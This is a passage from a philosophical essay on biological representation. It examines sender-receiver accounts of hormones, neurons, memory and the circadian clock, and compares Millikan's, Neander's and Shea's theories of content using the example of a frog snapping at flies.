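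Artiga and Butlin may disagree less about crickets than about hormones, and vasopressin is the clearer point of disagreement. The cricket's AN2 neuron passes Butlin's test if the cricket has a steering mechanism that it also uses for other purposes, and a separate mechanism that responds to AN2. It fails if the cells that respond to AN2 are themselves part of the steering mechanism.

### What each side has to accept

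Both sides accept the causes and the functions, and that the hormone sometimes appears when it shouldn't. They disagree about whether "representation" should apply wherever those functions exist or only where the word makes something easier to explain. Schulte (2019) replied in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism* that the argument Artiga had answered was not the real explanatory challenge, and that nothing in Artiga's defence met that challenge. Artiga's answer was that if content consists in certain functions, explanations by function do not exclude explanations by content. But the same answer would protect any theory that equates content with functions, including one that gave content to the spark in the pistol, so it can't show that his theory equates content with the right functions.

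A liberal therefore needs some other way to exclude the spark, and Artiga briefly sketches two. The first is that a sign is arbitrary, so a different vehicle could have done the same job. The second is that the response to a sign succeeds only because of the state of affairs it signals. If I give you food, the food itself does you good, but if I tell you where food is, my words do you good only because the food is there. Saliva, which Sterelny had offered as an absurd case of a "representation" of food, fails this second test because it helps to digest the food. The spark would fail too, because its own heat sets off the powder. Vasopressin would pass both tests, because another molecule could have fitted a different receptor, and saving water is useful only because of the state of the blood. This seems a more promising way to separate the hormone from the pistol than the identity of content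 and function, though it would still include silk trees, and probably bacteria. A liberal has to accept that, and also that attributing content to a state implies very little about the intelligence of whatever contains it.

Those who want a stricter standard must treat much of the ordinary language of biology as figurative. If vasopressin has no content, a patient who secretes it when their blood is normal has a malfunction, but the hormone is not a false message. They must also accept that whether a state is a representation can depend on wiring that doesn't affect what the state tracks or what it is for. On Butlin's condition, two animals could release the same hormone in the same circumstances, with the same benefit, yet it could be a representation only in the animal whose detecting and acting parts were separate. That is less strange if being a sender-receiver system is a matter of degree,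 as Planer and Godfrey-Smith hold. The vasopressin system would then be a clear case in that it has a distinct producer, vehicle and consumer, but a poor one in that the consumer can do little with the hormone.

To learn what a raised level of vasopressin indicates, both sides recommend finding out what releases it, what responds to it, and when the response is useful. Their predictions would differ only if "representation" implied something more, such as that the state can combine with other information, as the bee's scent state combines with its memory of where the flowers are. There is no sign of anything like that in the kidney.

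## Looking for them in the brain: neural activity and memory

Vasopressin is easy to tell apart from the organs that send and receive it, but neural activity is much harder to tell apart from the neurons that send and receive it. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to other neurons. At each junction, or synapse, a spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Almost every neuron in the brain receives signals from some neurons and sends signals to others, and these signals are the neurons' own activity.

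Planer and Godfrey-Smith trace the difficulty to what neurons came to do as they evolved. Early writers emphasised conduction, which lets one part of an animal react quickly to events at another. A neuron that only conducted would be a fairly good go-between in Lewis's sense. But neurons also create activity. Their processing includes filtering inputs and inference from them, and they produce some patterns that may not count as information processing at all. Godfrey-Smith adds that, except in very simple systems, sender and sign are not separate in the brain, because a network of later processes uses the activity of earlier ones.

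Being downstream is therefore not enough to make something a receiver. Suppose researchers record someone's brain activity during a decision about whether to eat an apple, and find that it differs between ripe and unripe apples. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use this imaginary experiment to show how many things such activity could be. It might track colour rather than ripeness, which the researchers could check with a variety that can stay green when ripe. It might also have spilled over from a neighbouring area into one with no role in processing ripeness. The second area is downstream of the first, but its activity is informative without being used, like the by-product in Calcott and colleagues' model organism. Pohl and colleagues call a neural response functional only if it makes the information available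 to other processes, such as the choice to eat.

### Signs to calculate with

The brain also uses internal signs to compute, whereas signs between animals mostly just transmit information. The lanterns only had to get a fact from the tower to Revere. Planer and Godfrey-Smith argue that signs inside a brain serve computation at least as much as transmission, because the brain combines them to work out things that none of them indicates alone.

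Their example is an animal that hides food in many places and can work out which of any two items it hid more recently. Suppose each item has its own pair of neurons, and the connection between those neurons is stronger the more recently the animal hid the item. To compare two items, the brain only has to find which connection is stronger, and the same procedure works for any two items.

Now suppose that the strengths stand for times in no particular order. A weak connection might mean an hour, a medium one three days and a strong one a single day. Each strength carries as much information as before, but comparing two of them no longer shows which item is older. The animal would have to store a separate answer for every pair of strengths, which means 45 answers for ten distinguishable strengths and 4,950 for a hundred.

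Planer and Godfrey-Smith call a set of signs "nominal" if nothing uses the relations between them. The lantern code is nominal, since it makes no difference that two lanterns are more than one. A set is "organized" if its users make use of such a relation. For example, an animal might call more loudly the closer a predator is, and its neighbours might run faster when the call is louder. If the neighbours reacted only to whether there was a call, the relation between loudness and distance would still exist, but nothing would use it. A set is "encoded" if an exact rule links its signs to what they stand for. If a predator N metres away always produced a call of 110 − N decibels, a call of 80 decibels would mean a predator 30 metres away.

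Planer and Godfrey-Smith suspect that organization and computation reinforce each other. Orderly signs make calculation easier, and easier calculation makes it worthwhile to represent more of the world. This may partly explain why signs with anything like grammar are so rare in animal communication. Such signs might be much more common inside animals, where there is more to calculate.

The format of a signal can matter even when the signal clearly contains the information. The retina's output contains information about which object is in view, but later stages of vision have to rework it before a simple decoder could identify the object. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a classic case of useful information in an unusable format. The paper distinguishes states that merely carry information, states that the system could use, and states that it does use.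 Computer scientists often call all three "representations", while many philosophers reserve the word for states that the system uses.

### What a receiver has to be able to do

In 2012 the philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether neurons are the right kind of thing to receive a meaningful signal. She set two requirements for a receiver. It must be competent, meaning it can get rewards from its environment by acting on signals, and it must have some flexibility in how it responds to them. Revere meets both, since he gains from having the defenders in the right place and could respond to a lantern in more than one way.

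In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin describe how Cao applied this to the brain. The possible signals she considered were spikes, the chemicals released at synapses, and patterns of spikes across many neurons. The possible receivers were the cells on either side of a synapse and whole assemblies of neurons.

Cao allows that a single neuron on the receiving side of a synapse can credibly be described as a receiver, but the world it could learn about is tiny. At best the signal would mean something like "I'm active! I'm active!" The neuron responds to local chemistry and rewards, which evolution has coordinated with what is good for the animal, but it has no access to the animal's surroundings. Cao compares it to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules for matching symbols.

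Larger groups of neurons do only a little better, and Cao grants them a minimal kind of meaningful information. Only a whole animal clearly has both competence and flexibility. It can eat, hide or flee, and it gains or loses depending on which it does. Cao concludes that the best example of a system that uses meaningful information is "not the brain or parts of it, but the whole organism". Any particular set of neurons contributes only a small part.

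Rathkopf, in *What kind of information is brain information?*, gives two reasons for thinking that the spikes of a single neuron have no meaning, one of which draws on Cao. An animal's behaviour depends on so many neurons that a single neuron's spikes rarely cause any particular action, so there is usually no action whose success could determine what the spikes mean. This seems a serious difficulty, but it doesn't apply to some neurons, such as the cricket's AN2, which makes the insect turn away from bats.

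Rathkopf's other reason is that most neurons do not divide. Some bacteria release a chemical when they are crowded and then form a protective film together. These bacteria leave descendants, so natural selection gives them interests of their own, but neurons have no such lineages. This argument would exclude too much for anyone who accepts Millikan's account, because a kidney has a function in Millikan's sense without leaving descendants, and a neuron can have one in the same way.

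The flexibility requirement is also open to question, since Butlin rejected a similar one in favour of separate mechanisms for detecting and acting. Even so, Cao's argument identifies a common mistake. Researchers find that a neuron fires when there is a vertical edge at one point in the visual field, and conclude that it signals the edge to the next neuron. But the next neuron can't do anything about edges. If the activity means that there is an edge, it does so because of what the animal eventually does with the help of very many such neurons.

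Neurons do carry information in the statistical sense. Rathkopf cites measurements of 133 bits a second for an auditory neuron in a frog and 294 for a sensory neuron in a cricket. About 90% of the variation in the frog neuron's firing carries information about the stimulus, compared with about half in the cricket's. He also points out that experimenters can get figures like these only by choosing stimuli that suit the neuron, so the measurements already depend on a judgement about what the neuron is for. A correlation alone would be of little interest, because almost everything in a network as densely connected as the brain correlates with something.

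Hutto and Myin extend Cao's conclusion about single neurons to all neural activity. They hold that the brain responds to information but contains no content. The neuroscientist Eric Thomson objected that physiologists measure the information in neural responses all the time and use it to explain behaviour, and that psychology had done badly when it ignored internal states that carry information. Hutto and Myin could accept the measurements, since they too think that neural activity covaries with the world. But Cao's argument doesn't support their conclusion. She denies that a neuron is the consumer of signs about the world, but neural activity could still be a sign whose consumer is the animal. To rule that out, Hutto and Myin need their separate argument against teleosemantics.

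### Messages to a later self

Memory can fit the sender-receiver pattern even if the parts of a brain do not. An animal may see a good hiding place at noon but not need it until a predator appears at dusk, when it may no longer be able to see the hiding place. Godfrey-Smith describes memory as a way of sending messages from the earlier self, which has access to the facts, to the later self, which can act on them. Whatever marks the experience leaves in the brain serve as the signal.

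The two selves are more like Lewis's players than any two organs are, because each has a full set of beliefs and desires. People can therefore communicate with their later selves using ordinary external signs, such as a note on the door or a diary. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering also leaves marks that it later uses. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that a person's stages can have conflicting interests, while the parts of a body rarely do. For example, someone who hands over their car keys at the start of a party is trying to restrict what a later self can do.

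Researchers disagree about whether memory in the brain works like a diary, in which writing and reading are separate acts. They are also separate in a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, which makes marks on a tape and can return to them later. Randy Gallistel and Adam King argued in a 2009 book that brains must have a similar "addressable read/write memory", because they could not otherwise do what they evidently do.

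In a later debate, Gallistel illustrated the kind of ability he has in mind with animals that steer by the sun. The neuroscientist Brette (2019) quotes the example in *Neural coding* to disagree with it. To fly in a given compass direction, the animal has to know how far to one side of the sun to aim. If its course is 200 degrees and the sun stands at 150, it must keep the sun 50 degrees to its left. Gallistel says that the brain must subtract one angle from the other and, if the animal learned its course on an earlier trip, must also have stored that course in a form it can use in the subtraction.

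Most neuroscientists describe memory differently. Godfrey-Smith quotes Christof Koch's remark that "memory is everywhere, intermixed with computational elements". On this view, experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others. When activity later reaches a strengthened synapse, the next neuron is more likely to fire, and the animal behaves differently. No part of the brain has to look up how strong the synapse is. John Donahoe defended this view in a review of Gallistel and King's book, writing that the brain has a "write-only" memory. Gallistel replied that there would be no point in writing something that nothing could read. Godfrey-Smith suggests that "write-activate" would be a better name, because the changes to synapses affect later behaviour without anything reading them.

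In the hidden food example, a stronger connection in a write-activate memory might simply make the animal more likely to go to the newer item. In a read/write memory, something would compare the two connections and make the result available for other purposes. The animal would behave the same way with either memory in simple cases, but not if it discovered that one kind of food spoils quickly and another improves with age. With a read/write memory, it could use the same records to look for new items of the first kind and old items of the second, whereas an animal with a fixed tendency to go to the newer item would go to the wrong place half the time.

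So flexible behaviour is some evidence for a reader. Brette objects to inferring more than that, because an animal can behave as if it subtracted angles without any part of its brain encoding the angles. He seems right about the subtraction, but his objection shows only that observing behaviour cannot settle whether Gallistel is right about memory. For Godfrey-Smith, the dispute is about whether neural memory is a clear case of a sender-receiver system or a partial one in which sign and user are entangled.

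The genome, by contrast, is a memory with a clear reader but, on Godfrey-Smith's view, no sender. The reader is the machinery in each cell that copies stretches of DNA and builds proteins from the copies. In 1958 the biologist David Nanney compared the genome to a library, and Godfrey-Smith develops the comparison by treating the genome as the cell's memory of how to make useful proteins.

Other philosophers and biologists have looked for a sender. Shea has applied a version of the sender-receiver model to genes, as have Carl Bergstrom and Martin Rosvall, and they might answer that the previous generation sends the message. Godfrey-Smith replies that the accurate copying of DNA from cell to cell is an adaptation, but the process that put useful sequences in the DNA is not. The shorter-term chemical marks that help control which genes a cell uses, however, have writers.

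| | What leaves the mark | What happens to it later |
|---|---|---|
| **Diary** | the earlier self writes it | the later self reads it |
| **Brain, according to Gallistel and King** | a mechanism writes it in response to experience | another mechanism reads it |
| **Brain, on the mainstream view** | a mechanism writes it in response to experience | it alters later activity without a reader |
| **Genome, according to Godfrey-Smith** | mutation and selection, with no writer | the cell's machinery reads it |

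The genome has no writer, which affects what it could be said to mean. Richard Dawkins has suggested that an animal's genes describe the worlds in which its ancestors lived. Godfrey-Smith thinks genes are more like the memory of a song or a routine, which concerns what to do, not how things are. He classes DNA as a special kind of cue because no producer ever adjusted the sequences in response to the facts.

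### A clock whose outputs do not give the time

The suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small region of the hypothalamus, keeps a mammal's activities in step with the day. Viera argues in *Representation Without Informative Signalling* that it represents the time of day without signalling the time to anything else. If so, this would be a problem for the view that content belongs fundamentally to signals.

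The animal depends heavily on this clock. When researchers released chipmunks with a damaged nucleus into the wild, they were active at night, and weasels killed them at a much higher rate than they killed intact chipmunks. Other researchers trained rats to expect heat at a certain time of day, and the rats learned to lower their body temperature beforehand. After damage to the nucleus, the rats still lowered their temperature, but at the wrong time.

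1. Inside each cell of the nucleus, one pair of proteins switches on the genes for another pair. As the second pair builds up, it blocks the first, and this back-and-forth takes about 24 hours.
2. A cell on its own soon drifts. Neighbouring cells regulate one another, so the nucleus as a whole keeps a steady rhythm, which light from the eyes helps to set.
3. Different groups of cells are most active at different times. When certain groups reach their peak, each sends a fixed mixture of chemicals to its own target, such as the system that controls the hormone melatonin.
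4. The target responds in one fixed way.

When days lengthen, animals migrate, or food becomes available at new hours, the nucleus changes when it produces an output, but not the output itself. The signal that controls melatonin might come at eight in the evening at one time of year and at ten at another, and the target could not detect the difference. Viera concludes that the output does not transmit the time of day. The state of the whole nucleus does carry this information, because its overall rhythm stays stable while individual outputs shift.

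By Skyrms's measure, an output could still carry quite a lot of information about the time. If it were equally likely to occur in any of four hours, it would reduce twenty-four possibilities to four, which provides log₂(24/4) ≈ 2.6 of the roughly 4.6 bits needed to identify the hour. Viera accepts that the outputs may carry such ambiguous information. But an animal benefits from sleeping at the right hour, and narrowing the time to four possible hours does not explain how the animal picks the right one.

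Viera illustrates the arrangement with two parents whose children can't keep track of time. One parent calls out "It's 7:30!" and leaves the children to work out what to do. The other calls "school!" or "soccer!" at the right moment. The nucleus is like the second parent, who has to know the time but never tells the children what it is. Viera admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a parent reads the time from a watch, while the groups of cells that issue the nucleus's "commands" are themselves part of the clock.

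One reply is that the timing of an output is part of the sign. An output at ten o'clock carries perfect information about the time, because it occurs at ten o'clock. Viera answers that this makes no difference to the target, which would respond in the same way at noon. Yet a sign's timing can contribute to its meaning even if the receiver does nothing to interpret it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, following Millikan, note that an alarm call means something like "danger here now", and that animals need no special rule to interpret the "now", because they react when they hear the call. The signal to the melatonin system might similarly mean that conditions are right for sleep now, in which case it would be false if the clock were wrong.

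Viera considers a version of this reply in which each output is a command that also implies something about the world, and does not object to such contents. But they are about sleep or heat rather than the time of day, since the same command can come at different hours. The reply therefore allows that the nucleus sends meaningful signals to its targets, but leaves open whether it represents anything further.

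To show that it does, Viera compares it with alligators that gather every day when fishing boats come in. If the alligators are responding to the sound of the boats, then the activity in their ears also carries information about the time, but only by accident. If the boats came at a different hour, the alligators would gather at that hour instead. The nucleus is different because it controls many activities with one rhythm, so if something moves the whole rhythm earlier, many activities move with it. The chipmunk's clock carries information about weasels, but that doesn't explain why it is also good at regulating body temperature. The time of day explains the success of all these activities together.

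Someone who thinks that content needs signals might then look for them inside the nucleus, treating most of the nucleus as the sender and the groups of cells that produce outputs as receivers. Viera replies that cells are only known to interact with near neighbours, and that a chemical's effect on a cell depends on where the cell is in its own cycle. The overall pattern limits what each group does, somewhat as a vessel limits the movement of the molecules in it, but no group has to receive a message about the time. This is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because biologists do not yet know how the groups coordinate, and Viera concedes that the answer depends on future research.

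One could also deny that the clock represents anything, on the grounds that it is a producer and content belongs to what producers send. Viera thinks this would beg the question. Signals are supposed to be representations because they stand in for facts their receivers can't access, and the clock's state does the same. That is persuasive if standing in for something is enough. But on Millikan's account, a state must also have a consumer with a matching function, and the targets in the body respond to the clock's outputs, not to its state.

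Viera treats control as primary and signalling as one way of achieving it. A target with only one response just needs a trigger at the right moment, but a receiver that can do several things needs a signal that varies with the state of the world. In that case, it makes sense to say that the signal itself has content. This is close to Cao's requirement of flexibility, although Viera uses it to decide where the content is, while Cao uses it to decide whether there is a proper receiver. On either view, someone trying to read an internal state by recording only what passes from one part to another could miss the state that explains why the whole arrangement works.

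### Brette's case against neural codes

Viera still holds that brains contain representations, and so does Brette. But in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018), Brette argues that neuroscientists are wrong to picture representations as codes that one part of the brain sends and another part reads.

Part of his criticism is that when researchers report that a neuron encodes some property of a stimulus, they have usually found only that its firing varies with that property under particular conditions. The relation may change under other conditions. Many sensory neurons, for example, fire less and less if a stimulus stays constant, so the same firing rate can occur with a weak stimulus that has just begun or a strong one that began some time ago. The experimenter knows which it is, but the rest of the brain has no independent access to the stimulus. Anyone who claims that the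 brain decodes the firing rate has to explain how it allows for these changes.

Brette gives a cautionary example from research on hearing. Animals locate high-pitched sounds partly by the difference in loudness between their two ears. For decades, neuroscientists thought they had found the cells that encode this difference, in a part of the brainstem called the lateral superior olive. Their recordings correlated well with the difference, but in 2018 a team reported that the recordings came from the wrong cells. Researchers had missed the main cells that send signals on to other areas because those cells fire only briefly when a sound comes from one side.

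Brette also argues that codes need readers. A code is useful to someone who already knows what its symbols stand for, so if the brain's representations are codes, something in the brain must already understand them, and that understanding has to be explained in turn. This is a good objection to theories that take a reader's understanding for granted. It has less force against Skyrms's version of the signalling game, whose receivers need no understanding. A theorist who accepts Skyrms's version can agree with Brette that a correlation visible to the experimenter is not yet a code for the animal, which is why the theory requires a consumer.

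Brette's remaining objection is that talk of coding suggests a causal chain running from the world to an encoder, then to a decoder, and finally to behaviour. He compares this to a bureaucracy in which each official fills in a form and leaves it on the next official's desk. But neurons affect one another in loops, their timing matters, and the animal's movements change what it senses next. He thinks we can't assign encoding and decoding to separate parts of such a system.

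Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply that biologists assign functions to parts all the time. The heart circulates the blood and the kidneys clean it, even though the goal these functions serve belongs to the whole animal. An account of what a neuron encodes can likewise take the animal's goals into account. They add that a coding analysis can describe how each element affects the next even when the system as a whole is circular, and that engineers regularly approximate continuous, circular systems by a series of simple steps.

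Brette responds with the example of three gears, each touching the other two. Any two of them would turn together, but the three are locked, and nobody could discover this by studying them in pairs. An account of the links can therefore leave out something essential about the whole. The parts of a working system can still have functions, though. In a set of gears that does turn, we can say what each gear is there to do if we have looked at how they all fit together. So Barack and Jaegle's point about functions still holds, and Brette's example shows why describing a single neuron and its stimulus is not enough to discover the neuron's function.

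Brette accepts that the language of communication suits some parts of the nervous system. Sense organs have to turn light or sound into a biological signal, and activity in the optic nerve flows almost entirely one way, from the eye to the brain, through a narrow channel. It is reasonable to ask how much information gets through there and how much noise comes with it. But he thinks the comparison does more harm than good deeper in the brain, where activity flows in both directions and the same neurons take part in many tasks.

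## Deciding what fixes the content, and whether anything does

Even when a state clearly has a producer and a consumer, we still have to work out what it means. Philosophers' usual example is a frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's view, its visual system enters a certain state, and its tongue darts out at the object. In Millikan's terms, the visual system is the producer, and the mechanisms that aim and fire the tongue are the consumer.

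Some invented numbers make the choices easier to compare. Suppose that 60% of the small dark moving things in a pond are flies and the other 40% are inedible specks. Catching a fly is worth 1 to the frog, and snapping at a speck costs it 0.2 in wasted effort. The frog can't tell them apart, so it snaps at everything, and a snap is worth on average

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.52.

Ignoring everything has a payoff of zero, so selection favours frogs that snap, and would do so as long as more than one in six of the things they snapped at were flies.

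The frog's state can be read in two ways without changing any fact about the frog or the pond. If the state means whatever triggers it, it means "fly or speck" and is true every time. If it means whatever makes snapping worthwhile, it means "fly" and is false four times in ten.

Only flies do the frog any good, but evolutionary gains and losses alone can't settle whether its state is a sign of flies or of small dark moving things. Martínez shows why in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, using a creature that grabs anything orange and round, which is usually a peach. The same reasoning applies to the frog. If the state is a sign of flies, 60% of its occurrences are hits worth 1 each and 40% are false alarms that lose 0.2 each. If it is a sign of small dark moving things, there are no false alarms, and the average hit is worth 0.52. The state contributes an average of 0.52 per snap either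 way, because the snaps and their results are the same under both descriptions.

The same problem arises with a more accurate animal. Dragonflies have neurons that fire when a small target moves across their view, and they catch their prey in about 95% of attempts. Artiga points out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that we can still ask what the firing means. Some candidate meanings are different points in the chain of causes, such as the mosquito and the pattern of light it casts on the eye. Others are properties of the same mosquito, which is black, small, nutritious and not poisonous. Artiga also rejects the idea that the firing means all of these at once, because although that content would be definite, no scientist would attribute it to a dragonfly.

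### What sets the state off

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever always causes it. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, pointed out that this makes error impossible. If a speck sets off the frog's state, the theory has to count specks as part of what the state represents, so the frog hasn't made a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives the state the content "fly or speck" instead of a single content, such as "fly", that can be false.

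One possible solution is to count only what causes the state in good conditions. In a pond without specks, only flies would set off the state, so it would mean "fly", but by the same reasoning it would mean "speck" in a pond without flies. To say that the first pond has the good conditions, we need some reason to think the state is about flies, which the theory was supposed to provide.

Dretske's answer was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it can sometimes fail to perform this function. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state indicates a fly in Dretske's strict sense only if the probability of a fly, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. In our pond it is 0.6. The frog's state has never indicated flies in this sense, so it's hard to see how indicating them could be its function. Dretske could count the absence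 of specks as a background condition, but then he would need an independent reason for choosing that condition.

Another difficulty worried him more, and he illustrated it with marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment where there is little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is a misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have done correctly. Selection favoured both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field. In the same way, the frog's visual system detects objects by responding to patterns of light on its retina, so its state might mean only that a certain pattern of light is present.

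In 1986 Dretske proposed that only an animal that can learn has states with determinate content. If an animal could learn to recognise flies by their buzz, their smell or any number of other signs, there would be no fixed list of nearby stimuli for its state to represent. All these signs would have only the flies in common. But if the frog's response is innate, its state would have no determinate content on this proposal, and neither would the states that innate human perceptual systems produce. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, so the original difficulty remains for innate states.

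### What makes snapping work

Millikan looks at how the consumer uses the state, which for the frog involves three steps.

1. Identify the consumer and its function. The tongue mechanism has the function of getting food into the frog.
2. Look at the past occasions when it performed that function in the way that led selection to preserve it.
3. Find what had to correspond to the state on those occasions to explain the success. There had to be a fly where the frog snapped.

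The state therefore means that there is a fly at a particular place now. By the same rule, a similar state at another time and place means that there is a fly there then. Strictly speaking, Millikan's answer is "frog food" rather than "fly", but in our example flies are the only food in the pond.

On this account, the state can mean "fly" without being reliable. If only one small dark moving thing in five were a fly, a snap would still be worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 on average, and the state would still mean "fly" even though it was false four times out of five. The account also excludes patterns of light as the content, since light on the retina doesn't feed the frog. Artiga agrees that it excludes them, but thinks it doesn't settle which property of the caught object the state represents. The frog got a meal partly because the object was a fly, partly because it was nutritious and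 partly because it was small enough to swallow.

Critics argue that Millikan's theory puts far too much into the content of a state. A frog can't benefit from a fly without oxygen and gravity, yet the state that makes it snap at the fly doesn't seem to be about either. Several of her interpreters reply that only conditions specific to the state count, which excludes oxygen because it is present whether or not the state occurs. This reply doesn't help when the fly is infected or a hungry crow is nearby. Snapping then does the frog no good, so on Millikan's theory the state would seem to mean "uninfected fly with no crow nearby".

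Millikan replies that the state could mean this only if the visual system had the function of making states that correspond to something so specific. To have that function, it would have to respond to stimuli that carry information about infections and crows, and she holds that no such stimuli exist. But they do exist if carrying information just means raising a probability. If one fly in ten is infected, a small dark moving thing is a healthy fly 54% of the time, which is presumably much more often than a random spot in the pond contains one. So Millikan needs a more demanding idea of information. Her reply also invites the objection that if the limits of the frog's eye keep infection out of the content, they should keep flies out too.

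Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to argue that Millikan's theory assigns the wrong contents. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf in that direction. Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red", since these kimu would eagerly run towards a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf.

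Millikan accepts the consequence. She thinks a state can represent something other than what causes it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not think that there is food in a certain direction, since it cannot see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. But wanting to see red seems a good enough reason, and it also explains what the kimu would do about the flag.

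### What the eye was selected to detect

The philosopher Karen Neander gives the opposite answer about both the frog and the kimu. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what its producer has the function of responding to, and responding to something means being caused by it to do something. Selection can favour a sensitivity only if some animals already have it. No frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured that sensitivity. It favoured frogs whose visual systems responded to small, dark, moving things. The frog's state therefore means that there is a small, dark, moving thing, and the kimu's state means "red".

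Neander excludes patterns of light by adding a condition about means and ends. The visual system responded to the light as a way of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the state represents the object. Some critics doubt that this condition fits her basic idea. Schulte thinks that it does, but that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, such as smell.

On this view, a frog that snaps at a speck has made no visual mistake, because it saw a small dark moving thing and there was one. Error is still possible, because frogs with damage to the brain's thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. But in our pond, 40% of snaps go wrong even though every state is true. If one frog catches a fly and its neighbour catches a speck, the truth of their states can't explain why only one has eaten.

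Neander could answer that a theory of vision doesn't have to explain this difference, because it lies in the frog's surroundings. She wants content to explain how an animal sees, and scientists who study vision generally hold that the visual system identifies the surface features of objects before anything "deeper", such as whether they are good to eat. Millikan wants content to explain why behaviour that depends on a state succeeds when it does. If these are different jobs, the frog example doesn't show that either philosopher is wrong about her own, though it does show that "the frog sees a fly" goes beyond the results of a vision experiment.

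Neander's theory is also limited to perception. A thought about tomorrow isn't caused by tomorrow, so something else must determine what it is about. Todd Ganson has objected that even within perception, some visual cues to distance are only statistically related to it, so distance doesn't cause the states that seem to represent it.

### Whether success needs information

Millikan's account can make explanations that appeal to content seem empty. Suppose we say that the frog ate because its state was true. If the state means whatever has to be there for snapping to work, we have said only that snapping worked because what it needs was there. In *Consumers Need Information* (2007), Shea argued that this is a general weakness of theories that define content only by how a state is used. He proposed that simple representations must also carry "correlational information", meaning that the state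 must change the probability of what it represents.

The frog's state meets this condition easily. If a fly is within reach at 5% of moments, the state raises that probability to 60%. A frog whose tongue fired at random moments would not meet it. If each miss lost the frog 0.2, it would lose 0.14 a snap on average. But if each miss lost it only 0.01, it would gain about 0.04 a snap, and selection could preserve the habit. Judged only by its use, the internal trigger for these snaps might seem to mean "fly", but Shea's condition rules that out because the trigger occurs no more often when there are flies. The condition also makes the explanation of success more substantial, because the real frog does well partly by snapping at the right moments.

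Millikan replied that we don't need to mention information to explain why behaviour succeeds when the representation behind it is true. Information becomes relevant when we ask what simple representational systems depend on. We can explain why snapping feeds a frog when there is a fly, and then explain separately how its eye gets into the right state often enough. Even for the second explanation, she prefers "locally recurrent natural information" to Shea's correlations. On this view, a sign can be informative where an animal lives without being informative everywhere. At the pond, small dark moving things are good evidence of flies, but they wouldn't be in a laboratory where someone was rolling beads past the frog.

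On both views, a working frog needs some informative connection with flies. They differ on whether that connection is part of what gives the state its content or part of the explanation of how the frog gets things right. This makes little practical difference to someone studying a real system, because a state with no statistical relation to its supposed content would be a poor candidate for having that content on either view.

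### Relations that a system exploits

Shea's 2018 theory, which he calls varitel semantics, does not require a producer and a consumer, which is an advantage in the brain, where the two roles are hard to separate. Shea starts from a task that a whole system performs, such as catching food. The range of inputs matters, as it did for vasopressin, but the theory also requires an explanation of why the system came to perform the task. This can be natural selection, learning, the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival, or design. The system must also have internal components whose relations to the world it exploits to perform the task.

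One such relation is correlation. The frog's state correlates with small dark moving things and with flies, but the correlation with flies explains how the frog feeds itself. So the content is again "fly", and some of the objections to Millikan apply to Shea too. An infected fly, for example, is as much of a problem for Shea as for Millikan.

The other main relation is structural correspondence, in which relations between internal components mirror relations between things in the world. On an ordinary map, the points for two towns are close together if the towns are. The standard example from neuroscience is navigation in rats. A rat's hippocampus contains cells that each fire when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places also tend to fire one after another when the rat is resting or has paused. If the rat uses these sequences to choose a route, then the tendency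 of one cell to fire after another represents that their places are next to each other. This content is false if a wall now separates the two places.

Correlation does not give this result as easily, because the rat's brain can run through the sequence when the rat is in neither place, and nothing at either place needs to be causing the activity at the time. A theory based on structural correspondence can therefore cover planning and memory more naturally than one that starts from detection in the frog's eye.

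But structural correspondences are easy to find. Given enough parts, we can match almost any set of things to almost any other set so that some relation carries over. Shea therefore counts a correspondence only if the system uses it. The frog's brain has an orderly map of its field of view, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring places. If each cell just triggers its own fixed movement of the tongue, the frog isn't using the layout, and an experimenter could rearrange the cells without affecting the frog as long as the connections stayed the same. So the orderly layout is not evidence that the frog uses it as a map.

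Ganson thinks Shea's boundary between systems with and without representations makes no important difference to explanation. When a system has no dedicated consumer, an investigator also has more freedom in deciding what the task is. If the frog's task is to catch food, its state means "fly", but if the task is only to hit small moving targets, the state's correlation with those targets explains the frog's success. Shea can appeal to history to decide between these tasks, since hitting inedible specks never helped to preserve the habit of snapping.

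### Several relations and no single meaning

Planer and Godfrey-Smith recognise several relations between signs and the world, and decline to pick out any of them as the meaning. The frog illustrates why that is attractive. Its state guarantees that there is a small dark moving thing, it raises the probability of a fly to 0.6, and flies explain why snapping benefits the frog. Nobody in the dispute denies any of these facts, so we could report all three without asking which is the real meaning.

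Whether a state is in error then depends on which relation we have in mind. A frog that snaps at a speck makes a mistake if we take its internal state to be about flies, but not if we take it to be about small dark moving things. That may be acceptable for a frog, but if a person believes there is milk in the fridge, it sounds odd to say that whether the belief is false depends on which relation interests us.

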